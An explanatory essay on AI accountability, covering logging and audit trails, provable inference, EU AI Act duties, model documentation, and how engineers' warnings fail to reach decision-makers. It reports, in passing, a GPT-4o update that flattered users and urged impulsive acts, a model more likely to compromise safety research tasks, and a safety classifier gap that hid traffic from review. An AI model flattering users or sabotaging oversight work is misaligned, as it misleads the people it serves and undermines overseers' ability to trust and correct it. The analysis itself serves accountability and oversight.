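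Thinking Machines also rewrote the software so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with one component improved. The company had not tried hard to optimise the software, and both it and the Chinese developer DeepSeek report much smaller slowdowns in their own training runs. But only the vendor can make this change to a rented model, and a different chip or software version can still alter the result, so anyone who wants exact replays has to record the chip and software version too.

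### The filter that kept no record

A list of items to record doesn't help if a setting turns the recording off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that this happened at Anthropic, citing the company's August Risk Report.

In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers, programs that check exchanges with the models and block any that might help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic also has people talk to its models and rate the answers to provide feedback for training. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where these people worked. About 50,000 people had access without the classifiers, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

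The cause was a setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The raw transcripts still existed, but nobody had a reason to search them. Without a working filter, the platform would have looked to a reviewer like one with no misuse.

Outside vendors had vetted most of these people, and many vendors had no screening that could have stopped someone who wanted to build a weapon. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors, for example as a red-teamer, who tries to make a model misbehave.

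After discovering the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had both legitimate and potentially harmful uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

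This is fairly reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teaming transcripts, because a sample of 30 has only about a one in four chance of including a problem that affects one in a hundred of them. The review also depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed, which is hard to estimate without a known case of misuse to test it on.

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open, and rated the risk as very low. The company now writes that this report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has raised the February rating to low. It also says the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi agrees that this is the right thing to worry about, and finds it revealing that such mistakes tend to last so long and affect so much traffic.

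The Next Web describes a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic learned of this only when an outsider tipped it off in April 2026. It cut off the contractors' access within 90 minutes, then used the logs to find out what they had done.

Anthropic plans to gather and keep logs of all critical AI development activity and have AI search them for problems. A much simpler check might have caught the classifier gap by comparing the number of exchanges on each platform with the number of classifier results. On these platforms, it would have shown 133 million exchanges and no results. The insurer could likewise compare the number of refusal letters it sends each day with the number of complete records.

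### Records of changes, and access to them

The insurer also needs a record of changes to the system. If refusals double in one week, the files on individual claims may all look normal, and staff will need to know what changed in the system that week.

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on the social network X. According to the company's statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone had changed the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May to direct Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI posted this explanation the next day and had reversed the change. OpenAI took months to trace its models'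 habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal. A system prompt is much easier to investigate, because staff can compare the old and new versions.

Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) points out that the statement did not identify who had made the change. It said only that the person had circumvented the review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some of its sources. After the May incident, xAI promised more checks and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and began to publish its system prompts so that the public could comment on every change.

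Publishing a prompt is useful only if the model receives that same prompt. A stronger safeguard would be for the insurer's software to load prompts only from a store that records the author, the approver, the time and the exact change, and rejects any change without an approval. Staff could still make a bad change, but the record would show who made it.

Records are also of little use to engineers who aren't allowed to read them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says users began complaining in early August 2025 that Claude's answers had got worse. At first the company couldn't distinguish these complaints from normal feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August. It found three separate bugs in the infrastructure that runs the model. Its own tests had missed them, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

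Privacy rules made the bugs harder to diagnose. Anthropic says its internal controls limit how and when engineers can see users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore couldn't examine the faulty exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs. Each bug also caused different symptoms on different platforms. The company had no clear way to connect the complaints with its recent changes, according to an unofficial summary, learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately link them to a routine change made around that time.

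The controls had a good purpose, and an insurer has similar reasons to restrict access, since claims files contain bank details and sometimes medical histories. But the insurer can let an investigator open the files on a disputed claim for a limited time, and record who opened them and why. Anthropic has since moved in this direction. In the Hacker News thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, lebovic links to a newer rule under which the company keeps all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days. Anthropic promises to log human access to this data and not to train on it.

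### Protecting records from later alteration

By September the insurer has a motive to alter its records. An employee could replace the old policy wording in the file with the correct wording, or add a note that the claims handler had checked the photos, and the policyholder would have no way to tell.

A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, called its hash. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

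hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here rₙ is the nth record, hₙ is its hash and H is the hash function. If the employee edits record 3,500 out of 10,000, its hash no longer matches the stored one. Replacing the stored hash causes a mismatch at record 3,501, replacing that one causes a mismatch at record 3,502, and so on to the end of the chain.

But a computer can recalculate 6,500 hashes in a fraction of a second, so an employee who controls the whole chain can rewrite it without leaving a mismatch. The insurer therefore needs to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere it can't alter it, for example by sending it to an outside auditor every night. Any later change to an earlier record then produces a final hash that differs from the auditor's copy. The auditor doesn't need to see any claims, because the hash reveals practically nothing about them. If the insurer stores the files separately and chains only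 their hashes, it can also delete a customer's file when privacy law requires it without breaking the chain.

Keeping the records under separate control also protects them from deletion. If the agent's logs go straight to a system that the claims department can read but not edit, someone in claims would need help from another department to delete them.

A hash chain can't show that a record was false when the software wrote it, or that the software failed to write one. Anthropic's classifier logs could have formed a valid hash chain during the eleven months when the setting kept traffic out of them.

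### Proving which model answered

The chain also can't confirm the model version, because the insurer copied that entry from the vendor. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way to check the version, using a prototype called FlashProve.

The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fits only one exact set of weights. For each reply, it produces a cryptographic proof that the model with those weights generated the text. Roughly, the proof encodes the whole computation so that a single false step causes errors in many places, and a few random checks will almost certainly find one. The customer can verify the proof without seeing the weights, which the vendor usually wants to keep secret.

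*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how the system performed when Anthropic and its collaborators tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. One high-end GPU can then prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is nearly 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. But proving a reply takes about 72 times as much GPU time as generating it, or 94 times at the heaviest load in the tests.

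FlashProve can't yet handle the insurer's case. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a limit of 1,024 tokens per request, or perhaps 750 words, and a policy wording alone is much longer. The GPU time may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because FlashProve makes its proofs after the model has replied. In principle, a vendor could store the requests and prove only the disputed replies. If one reply in a hundred were disputed, the proofs would add about 72% to the GPU time instead of multiplying it by 72.

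Anthropic's team has also proved the protocol secure in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Pogorelec adds that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues propose a method that avoids most of the computation needed for a full proof. The vendor records the intermediate results of the model's computation and commits to them with a tree of hashes, in which each hash covers the ones below it. A checker then asks to see a few randomly chosen entries, and the tree prevents the vendor from changing them after the request. The checker sees only a sample, so the evidence is weaker than a full proof.

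Such proofs would be useful to vendors as well as customers. Anthropic suggests that a developer could use them to detect tampering with its own servers. For the refused claim, a proof would establish which model replied to the agent's request, but not whether the request contained the right policy wording.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider, which is roughly the developer, to keep any logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period, and financial institutions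 keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law requires.

These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Systems already in use by the date that applies to them are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

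Even after that, the law may not help the policyholder. The Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not the handling of claims on home insurance, so the agent probably isn't high-risk. If it were, Article 12 would still not specify that the insurer must record the system prompt or the retrieved documents. The Act prescribes minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. (Separate duties to document a system's design don't cover individual decisions.)

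The legal minimum of six months is also short. An insurer that kept its logs only that long could have deleted the record of the 3 March refusal in early September, a week or two before the policyholder's letter arrived. A vendor that kept its copy for only 30 days would have deleted it in April. An insurer that wants to answer her should keep its records for at least as long as she can sue, which is usually several years.

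## What do model documents tell the people who rely on them?

The insurer's logs can show which version of a model recommended refusing a claim, but not what the developer built that version for, what data it was trained on or where it tends to fail. Somebody has to write those things down separately. Once the people who knew them have left, that document may be the organisation's only record of them.

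### Datasheets, cards and inventories

Makers of electronic components supply a datasheet with every part, listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed doing the same for training data. A datasheet covers a dataset's purpose, contents, collection method and suitable uses. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists some of the questions a datasheet answers, such as whether the data identifies people's race or gender, and whether those people knew their data was being collected. If the data for a loan model covers only applicants whom the bank accepted, the datasheet should mention that.

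A model card describes the trained model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then mostly at Google, proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). The card would be a page or two long and cover the model's version, intended use, training data, test data, results and caveats. They wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor results for one group. The card's intended readers included regulators, firms choosing between models, and other developers.

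A system card covers the whole product, including the filters and other safeguards around the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) describes the list of known weaknesses as perhaps the most useful part for a firm that adopts a system, because the firm can add its own controls to compensate for them. System cards have become much longer than the original model cards. Workroom Productions (2026) counts 6 pages of assessment in Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 and more than 200 pages in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview.

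A model inventory is a list of every model an organisation runs, including the ones it bought. US bank guidance has long expected banks to keep one. Each row gives a model's version, purpose, owner, supplier and last review, and links to its model card. Without an inventory, an organisation may not know which models lack a card, or which products will stop working when a vendor withdraws a model. A firm that rents one language model for ten products needs ten rows, because each product has its own system prompt and can fail in different ways.

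### A useful entry and an empty one

Here are two versions of a card for the bank's loan model.

| | Useful card | Empty card |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 4.2, in use since 3 February 2026 (replaced 4.1) | Latest version |
| Intended use | Personal loans of up to £25,000, but not mortgages or business loans | Supports credit decisions |
| Test result | Of 12,000 past borrowers whom the model would have accepted, 6% defaulted. Of the 310 who were self-employed, 3% did. | Performed strongly in extensive testing |
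| Weakness | Probably too strict with irregular incomes. Send self-employed applicants with two years of tax returns to an underwriter. | May produce inaccurate results |
| Not tested | Whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid | |
| Design choice | Leaves out postcodes, which closely tracked ethnicity in our data | |

The statements in the right-hand column are true, but they would be equally true of almost any model, so they don't help the model owner decide anything. The owner can act on the left-hand column, which rules out mortgages, sends some applicants to an underwriter and includes the sample sizes so that readers can judge the results. With 310 borrowers, the true default rate for the self-employed is probably between 1.5% and 5.5%, below the overall 6%. That suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model sets a higher bar for them. The left-hand column also contains claims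 that someone could check and find wrong.

Real model cards often resemble the right-hand column. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) criticises disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content" that appear without details of how the developer tested the model or what failures it saw. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) had already found that the information in model documents was often vague.

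### What developers publish

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the largest early study of model cards, examined Hugging Face, the site where many developers share their models. In October 2022, the site held 74,970 models. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A keyword search of the cards found a section on training in 74.3%, but one on limitations in only 17.4% and one on evaluation in 15.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section. About nine in ten of those sections contained a disclaimer, such as that the model was not intended for production.

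In a sample of 378 cards, *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that an average of 8.8% of the sections were empty and 2.3% had content that didn't match the heading.

Cards have since become nearly universal among popular models. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models in January 2026 and found a card for 99.6% and some safety information for 75.2%. These figures cover only popular models, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2022 ones. The researchers also identified safety information largely by keyword, so an empty disclaimer would count. How much a card contained depended on the developer and hardly at all on the number of downloads, so developers are probably not responding to user demand. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a close November study of 18 popular cards, found explicit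 material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them.

The best-known measure of transparency among large commercial developers is an annual index by university researchers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the inputs to a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then challenge their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

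The final average was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The companies disclosed least about inputs, where OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points. The average had been 58 in 2024, but 55 of the 100 indicators were new and many others were stricter, so the fall alone doesn't show that companies had become more secretive. Individual cases are better evidence. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

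The choice of checklist can greatly change a developer's ranking. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) places xAI among the top developers, with a score of about 80%. The paper covers different models and uses language models to do the scoring, but its checklist also gives 45% of the weight to safety tests and severe risks. A company that publishes a lot about safety and very little about its data can therefore rank near the top of one list and at the bottom of the other.

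All these studies measure what organisations publish, not what their staff know. AI21's staff evidently knew how to measure energy use, so the gap in 2025 was probably deliberate. IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean that its engineers can explain why its model gives a particular answer. The index's closest measure of internal opacity is a rule about information that another company holds, such as the energy use of a rented data centre. A developer can earn the point by stating that it doesn't have the figure and naming the company that does.

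### Longer documents, unverifiable results

Readers may be unable to check a system card's main claims even when it runs to 200 pages. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the card's strongest results, because these depended on internal test software, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. The analysts found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than those two companies about how its models compare with competitors'.

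They also objected to the card's presentation. It reported the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, but placed this under a reassuring headline. A model owner who read only the summary could easily have missed the finding.

Test results outside system cards have the same problem. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the results, the publisher had left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and test, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several had, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

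Documents for AI agents are scarcer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries across 30 widely used agents. Many developers rely on the card for the underlying language model, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and instructions. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four of the 30 agents had their own system card.

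### How a document goes wrong inside an organisation

Staff inside the bank can read unpublished documents, but these may describe a model the bank no longer uses. Mamirov and colleagues observe that developers rarely update their documents after major changes to a model. If the bank switches from version 4.1 to 4.2 and nobody revises the card, the model owner will look up test results for the old version. A simple safeguard is to have the software block any version that lacks a matching card.

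Published cards can go out of date within weeks. Anthropic rewrote passages of *claude fable 5*, the system card for that model, after changing one of the safeguards. The card's changelog lists the changes, but a bank that had filed the original version would have kept a wrong description unless somebody checked for updates.

Another fault is writing the document after the decision it should have informed. If the bank's committee approves the loan model on Monday and the data scientist writes the card on Thursday, the weaknesses she lists can't affect the approval. She also has a reason to make them sound minor, because her employer has already committed to the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy with a better order. Staff first write a report on a model's capabilities. If the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy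 then decide to release the model, the board receives the decision and the report "before moving forward".

Cards also tend to record a choice without the reason for it. Suppose the bank's card says only that the model leaves out postcodes. Two years later, a new engineer finds that adding them makes the predictions more accurate, and puts them back. She doesn't know that her predecessor removed them because they closely tracked ethnicity. Reasons also help readers judge ratings. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk from misaligned behaviour as low instead of very low, and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the intrusions during its hacking tests. Readers can tell that the new rating reflects those incidents and not a new test result.

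Finally, a document may list tests without saying what they could have missed. A model that fails in one case in a hundred has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. So a model with "no failures in 300 tests" could still fail on 100 of the 10,000 applications a bank handles each month. The kind of test matters as well as the number. Before the intrusions, Anthropic's auditors could hardly have reported that they had left out a kind of hacking exercise nobody had thought of, but a description of the conditions they did test would have let a reader notice the gap. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every evaluation report include its assumptions and limitations, who did the testing and what access they had.

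Model documents sometimes omit problems that their writers know about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that outside evaluators working inside AI companies may come under pressure to leave a near miss out of a summary because it did no harm, even if it revealed an important weakness. An internal author is probably under more pressure, because her career depends on the company.

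Bad documents usually have mundane causes. *Can AI be Auditable?* reports that developers, who often work on several projects at once, tend to see documentation as slow and optional, and that few rules specify what they must write or keep up to date. Yet when one of Liang's co-authors wrote detailed cards for an experiment, covering 42 models that other people had built, each card took an average of 40 minutes. Most of the effort goes into running the tests whose results belong in the card.

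### When the bank buys its model

A bank that buys a model depends on documents that it can't check against the developer's own records. Citigroup complained about missing training data, and Chae and colleagues point out that many developers train their models partly on the outputs of other models and rarely disclose which ones. The bank might use a second vendor's model to check the first without knowing that both learned from the same source and may share its mistakes.

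The bank also can't tell how far to trust a vendor's test scores. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. If the test questions were in the training data, the score partly measures memory. The choice of vendor makes some difference, though. Stanford CRFM's website *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that the four developers that mainly sell to businesses earned on average about five times as many points for transparency about inputs as the other nine.

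Even the model's name may be misleading. Simula's analysts report that Anthropic had added a safeguard to its new models that made them perform worse on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. The revised system card describes a different safeguard, probably its replacement, that hands such requests to an Opus model. This handover could still be easy to overlook. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, it recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so a firm that stored only the answers would have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

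But the bank can still learn a good deal by testing. It has past applications that the vendor has probably never seen, so it can measure the model's accuracy on its own customers. It can use paired applications to check for bias against the self-employed. It can also detect unannounced updates by running the same set of, say, 500 applications every week. If chance alone normally changes about 10 of the recommendations, the number would almost never exceed 20 without a real change to the model, so 30 changes in a week would be a good reason to call the vendor. The weekly test can show that the model has changed, but not what the vendor did or why. It would also miss a change that affects only a kind of applicant who is rare in the set.

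### What EU law requires developers to write down

The EU AI Act addresses several of these faults. From December 2027, Article 11 will require providers of high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into use, and to keep it up to date. An annex lists the minimum contents, which include the intended purpose, the version, the main design choices and the reasons for them, datasheets on the training data, signed and dated test reports, and later changes. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years, mainly so that regulators can inspect it. A bank that buys a finished credit-scoring product gets only the instructions for use that Article 13 requires, though these must cover the system's accuracy and known limitations.

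Article 53 covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models that a bank might rent, and has applied since August 2025. The developer must keep one set of documents for regulators that covers, among other things, how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found. It must give firms that build the model into their own AI systems a second set that enables them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The developer must also publish a summary of its training content.

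The second set is fairly thin. It must include the model's intended tasks, its size, its input limits, and the type and origin of the training data, but it need not include test results or reasons for design choices. Developers may also protect their trade secrets. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring tool on a rented model counts as the provider of a high-risk system, so it would have to write the full Article 11 documentation with only limited information about the model, the tool's most important component. Developers that release their weights under a free and open licence need not prepare either set, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

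The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with Article 53. It includes a standard form, with entries marked to show which go only to regulators and which also go to firms building on the model. Developers that sign the transparency chapter promise to update the form, keep old versions for ten years, and normally answer those firms' requests for further information within 14 days. A bank could use this promise to request the test results that the minimum list leaves out, but only if it needs them to understand the model or meet its own legal duties. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the Code scored slightly higher on their index, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. However, the Code was then only a few months old, and more open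 companies may have been more willing to sign.

### Do documents lead to better decisions?

There is much more evidence about how complete these documents are than about whether they help anyone. Liang and colleagues ran an experiment with the 42 cards that their co-author had written for popular models with little or no documentation. They added the cards in two batches in November 2022 and compared downloads over the next three weeks with those of 92 similar models. Average weekly downloads rose by 29% for the 16 models in the second batch, while downloads in the comparison group did not change significantly. The cards made no detectable difference for the 26 models in the first batch, which the researchers think may be due to the Thanksgiving holiday.

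Even a clear rise in downloads would show only that a card makes a model more attractive. A good card should sometimes discourage downloads, because a reader who learns that a model is unsuitable should not use it. A detailed card is also not a reliable sign of a good model. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) compared the cards of 500 models with the models' measured performance and found only a weak correlation.

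In a 2021 study, Karen Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while they used it. The eleven who also had a datasheet mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the others. This suggests that a document can help people notice a problem, at least when they have the document in front of them and know a researcher is listening. But the groups were small, and people who notice a problem don't necessarily make better decisions about it.

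Liang and colleagues called their experiment a first step and asked for larger randomised studies. For a more direct test, researchers could plant a fault in a loan model, as in the auditing games. They could describe the fault on page 40 of a long card for one group of model owners and on the first page of a short card for another, and give a third group no card. They could then count how many people in each group approved the model.

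## Why does what engineers know often fail to reach the people who decide?

A warning on page 40 of a model's documentation doesn't help a board that reads only a two-page summary. The bank's board approved the loan model without hearing what its data scientist had noticed about self-employed applicants, although nobody meant to hide anything.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*. She developed the idea in a 1996 book about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she expected to find that managers had cynically broken the rules, but found that NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and consistently followed it.

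### Reassurance passed upward

Challenger's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping between them. The design did not allow for erosion of these seals, but some eroded on the second shuttle flight. As Vaughan explains in *Changing NASA* (2006), the engineers examined the damage and calculated that the seals could tolerate even more, so flights continued. Each decision to accept some erosion became a precedent for the next.

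The engineers' risk assessments went through four levels of review before every launch. But the senior administrators depended on the engineers for information, so they heard that the erosion was acceptable. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure conceals the seriousness of a problem from the people who oversee it. They can miss how serious a problem is even when they receive the information. The presidential commission on the accident found that a 1985 review at NASA headquarters had received enough detail to require a repair before the next flight.

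### Knowledge split among teams

Sometimes nobody has the whole answer to pass on. In March 2022, a court-appointed expert in a lawsuit over Facebook's handling of personal data asked two of the company's engineers who could say where it stored all its data about a user. Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, doubted that any single person could and said finding out would take a significant team effort. He also said Facebook's engineers wrote few design documents and the code often served as its own documentation. After The Intercept reported the testimony that September, Facebook's parent company, Meta, replied that it should surprise nobody that a single engineer couldn't answer every such question.

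Facebook was resisting demands to hand over data at the time, so its witnesses had some reason to stress the difficulty. Still, the testimony is a good example of internal opacity without machine learning. Engineers had written the software that moved the data and could in principle trace where it went, but each team knew only its own part. The company needed somebody whose job was to combine what the teams knew, and explanation tools would not have helped.

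Knowledge can also fail to reach the engineers. *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues, 2025) describes an Australian hospital project to warn emergency staff when a waiting patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team planned the system around the official procedure, in which nurses regularly walk round the waiting area to check on patients. During development, the team learned that the nurses were too busy to make these rounds, something the nurses must have known all along.

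### Caveats that disappear from summaries

At the bank, the data scientist's finding passes through three summaries before it reaches the board.

| Document | What it contains about self-employed applicants |
|---|---|
| Data scientist's note | The model is probably too strict with them. The test included only 310, and we can't test the ones we refuse. |
| Validator's report | Results for some self-employed applicants look slightly conservative. Small sample. Monitor. |
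| Risk committee's minutes | Validated, with one minor item to monitor. |
| Paper for the board | The model has passed validation. |

Each entry is a defensible summary of the one above it, but nothing in the last one suggests a weakness. If each of the three summaries has a 70% chance of keeping a caveat, the caveat has about a 34% chance of reaching the board (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

The board needs the few caveats that could change its decision, rather than all of them. A long list can make each problem on it seem less serious, as the Challenger commission found with NASA's list of critical items. Here, one sentence would be enough: "The model is probably too strict with self-employed applicants, so an underwriter should review them."

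### The update that flattered its users

Sometimes a warning reaches the people who decide, but they give more weight to the numbers. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

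OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the decision. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Testing each change separately could not have revealed this combined effect.

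Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about changes in its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged flattery, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI also had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but this work was not yet part of the release process, which had no specific test for flattery.

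OpenAI then had to weigh the update's good results against the unease of a few testers. It released the update, and now says this was the wrong decision, but it doesn't say who made it.

The numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had partly trained the model to earn better ratings. Many people like flattery, so a flattering model should do well on such a test. The model would probably have done well whether or not it flattered users too much, but the testers would have been much less likely to feel uneasy if nothing was wrong.

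NASA's managers also gave more weight to numbers on the eve of the Challenger launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C) because cold could weaken the seals. In a conference call with 34 people in three places, managers pressed the engineers for data. Engineers usually had to prove a launch was safe, but Vaughan writes that this time they had to prove it was unsafe. They didn't have enough data to do so, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C).

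After withdrawing its update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was a matter of judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It also said that it would:

- give more weight to hands-on testing
- add tests for flattery to the release process
- sometimes let volunteers try a model early
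- explain the known limitations of even small updates

These were plans, published four days after the rollback began. The goblin case is a little evidence of what happened next. That November, staff checked a safety researcher's impression by counting words, but the result didn't alarm them.

### Where a model differs from a space shuttle

The comparison with Challenger has limits, because NASA couldn't call back a shuttle after launch. OpenAI noticed its model's flattery within two days, changed the system prompt that night and restored the old model by about Tuesday. A developer can therefore reasonably release a model despite more doubts than a launch director should accept. But it can withdraw a faulty model only if somebody notices the fault. The flattery was obvious to users, but slightly harsh credit assessments would not be.

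NASA also had a clearer standard. Its engineers could inspect the seals after a flight and compare the damage with a design that allowed none. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged flattery but set no measurable limit, so it was harder for staff to tell when the model had broken them.

Structural secrecy concerns knowledge that somebody in the organisation has, but with AI models, possibly nobody has it. This is partly a difference of degree, since the Challenger commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol understood why the seals were eroding. But Thiokol's engineers could name the part, the danger and a temperature. GPT-4o's testers could say only that something felt off, so even perfect communication would have given the decision-makers nothing more precise.

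A later shuttle accident involved a problem closer to AI's. In 2003, a piece of foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the damage caused the shuttle to break apart on its return, killing its crew of seven. Before the shuttle's return, engineers at Boeing had used a computer model called Crater to predict the damage. Brown, a historian writing in the same NASA volume as Vaughan, argues that they didn't know the model's limitations because a computer was doing the calculations.

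### Deadlines

In both shuttle accidents, the manager who heard the engineers' concerns was responsible for the schedule as well as for safety. After the foam strike, engineers wanted satellite pictures of Columbia's wing. Turning the shuttle for the pictures would have prolonged the mission and probably delayed an important later launch. Management refused because the engineers had not followed the proper procedure. Vaughan doesn't think the managers knowingly put the schedule ahead of the crew's lives. They already believed the foam was harmless, so the delay was the only drawback they saw.

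The bank's finance department can calculate what it costs to launch the loan model a month late, but the data scientist has no way to count the good self-employed applicants the model will refuse, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. A manager deciding whether to delay the launch will be tempted to treat the cost of those refusals as zero.

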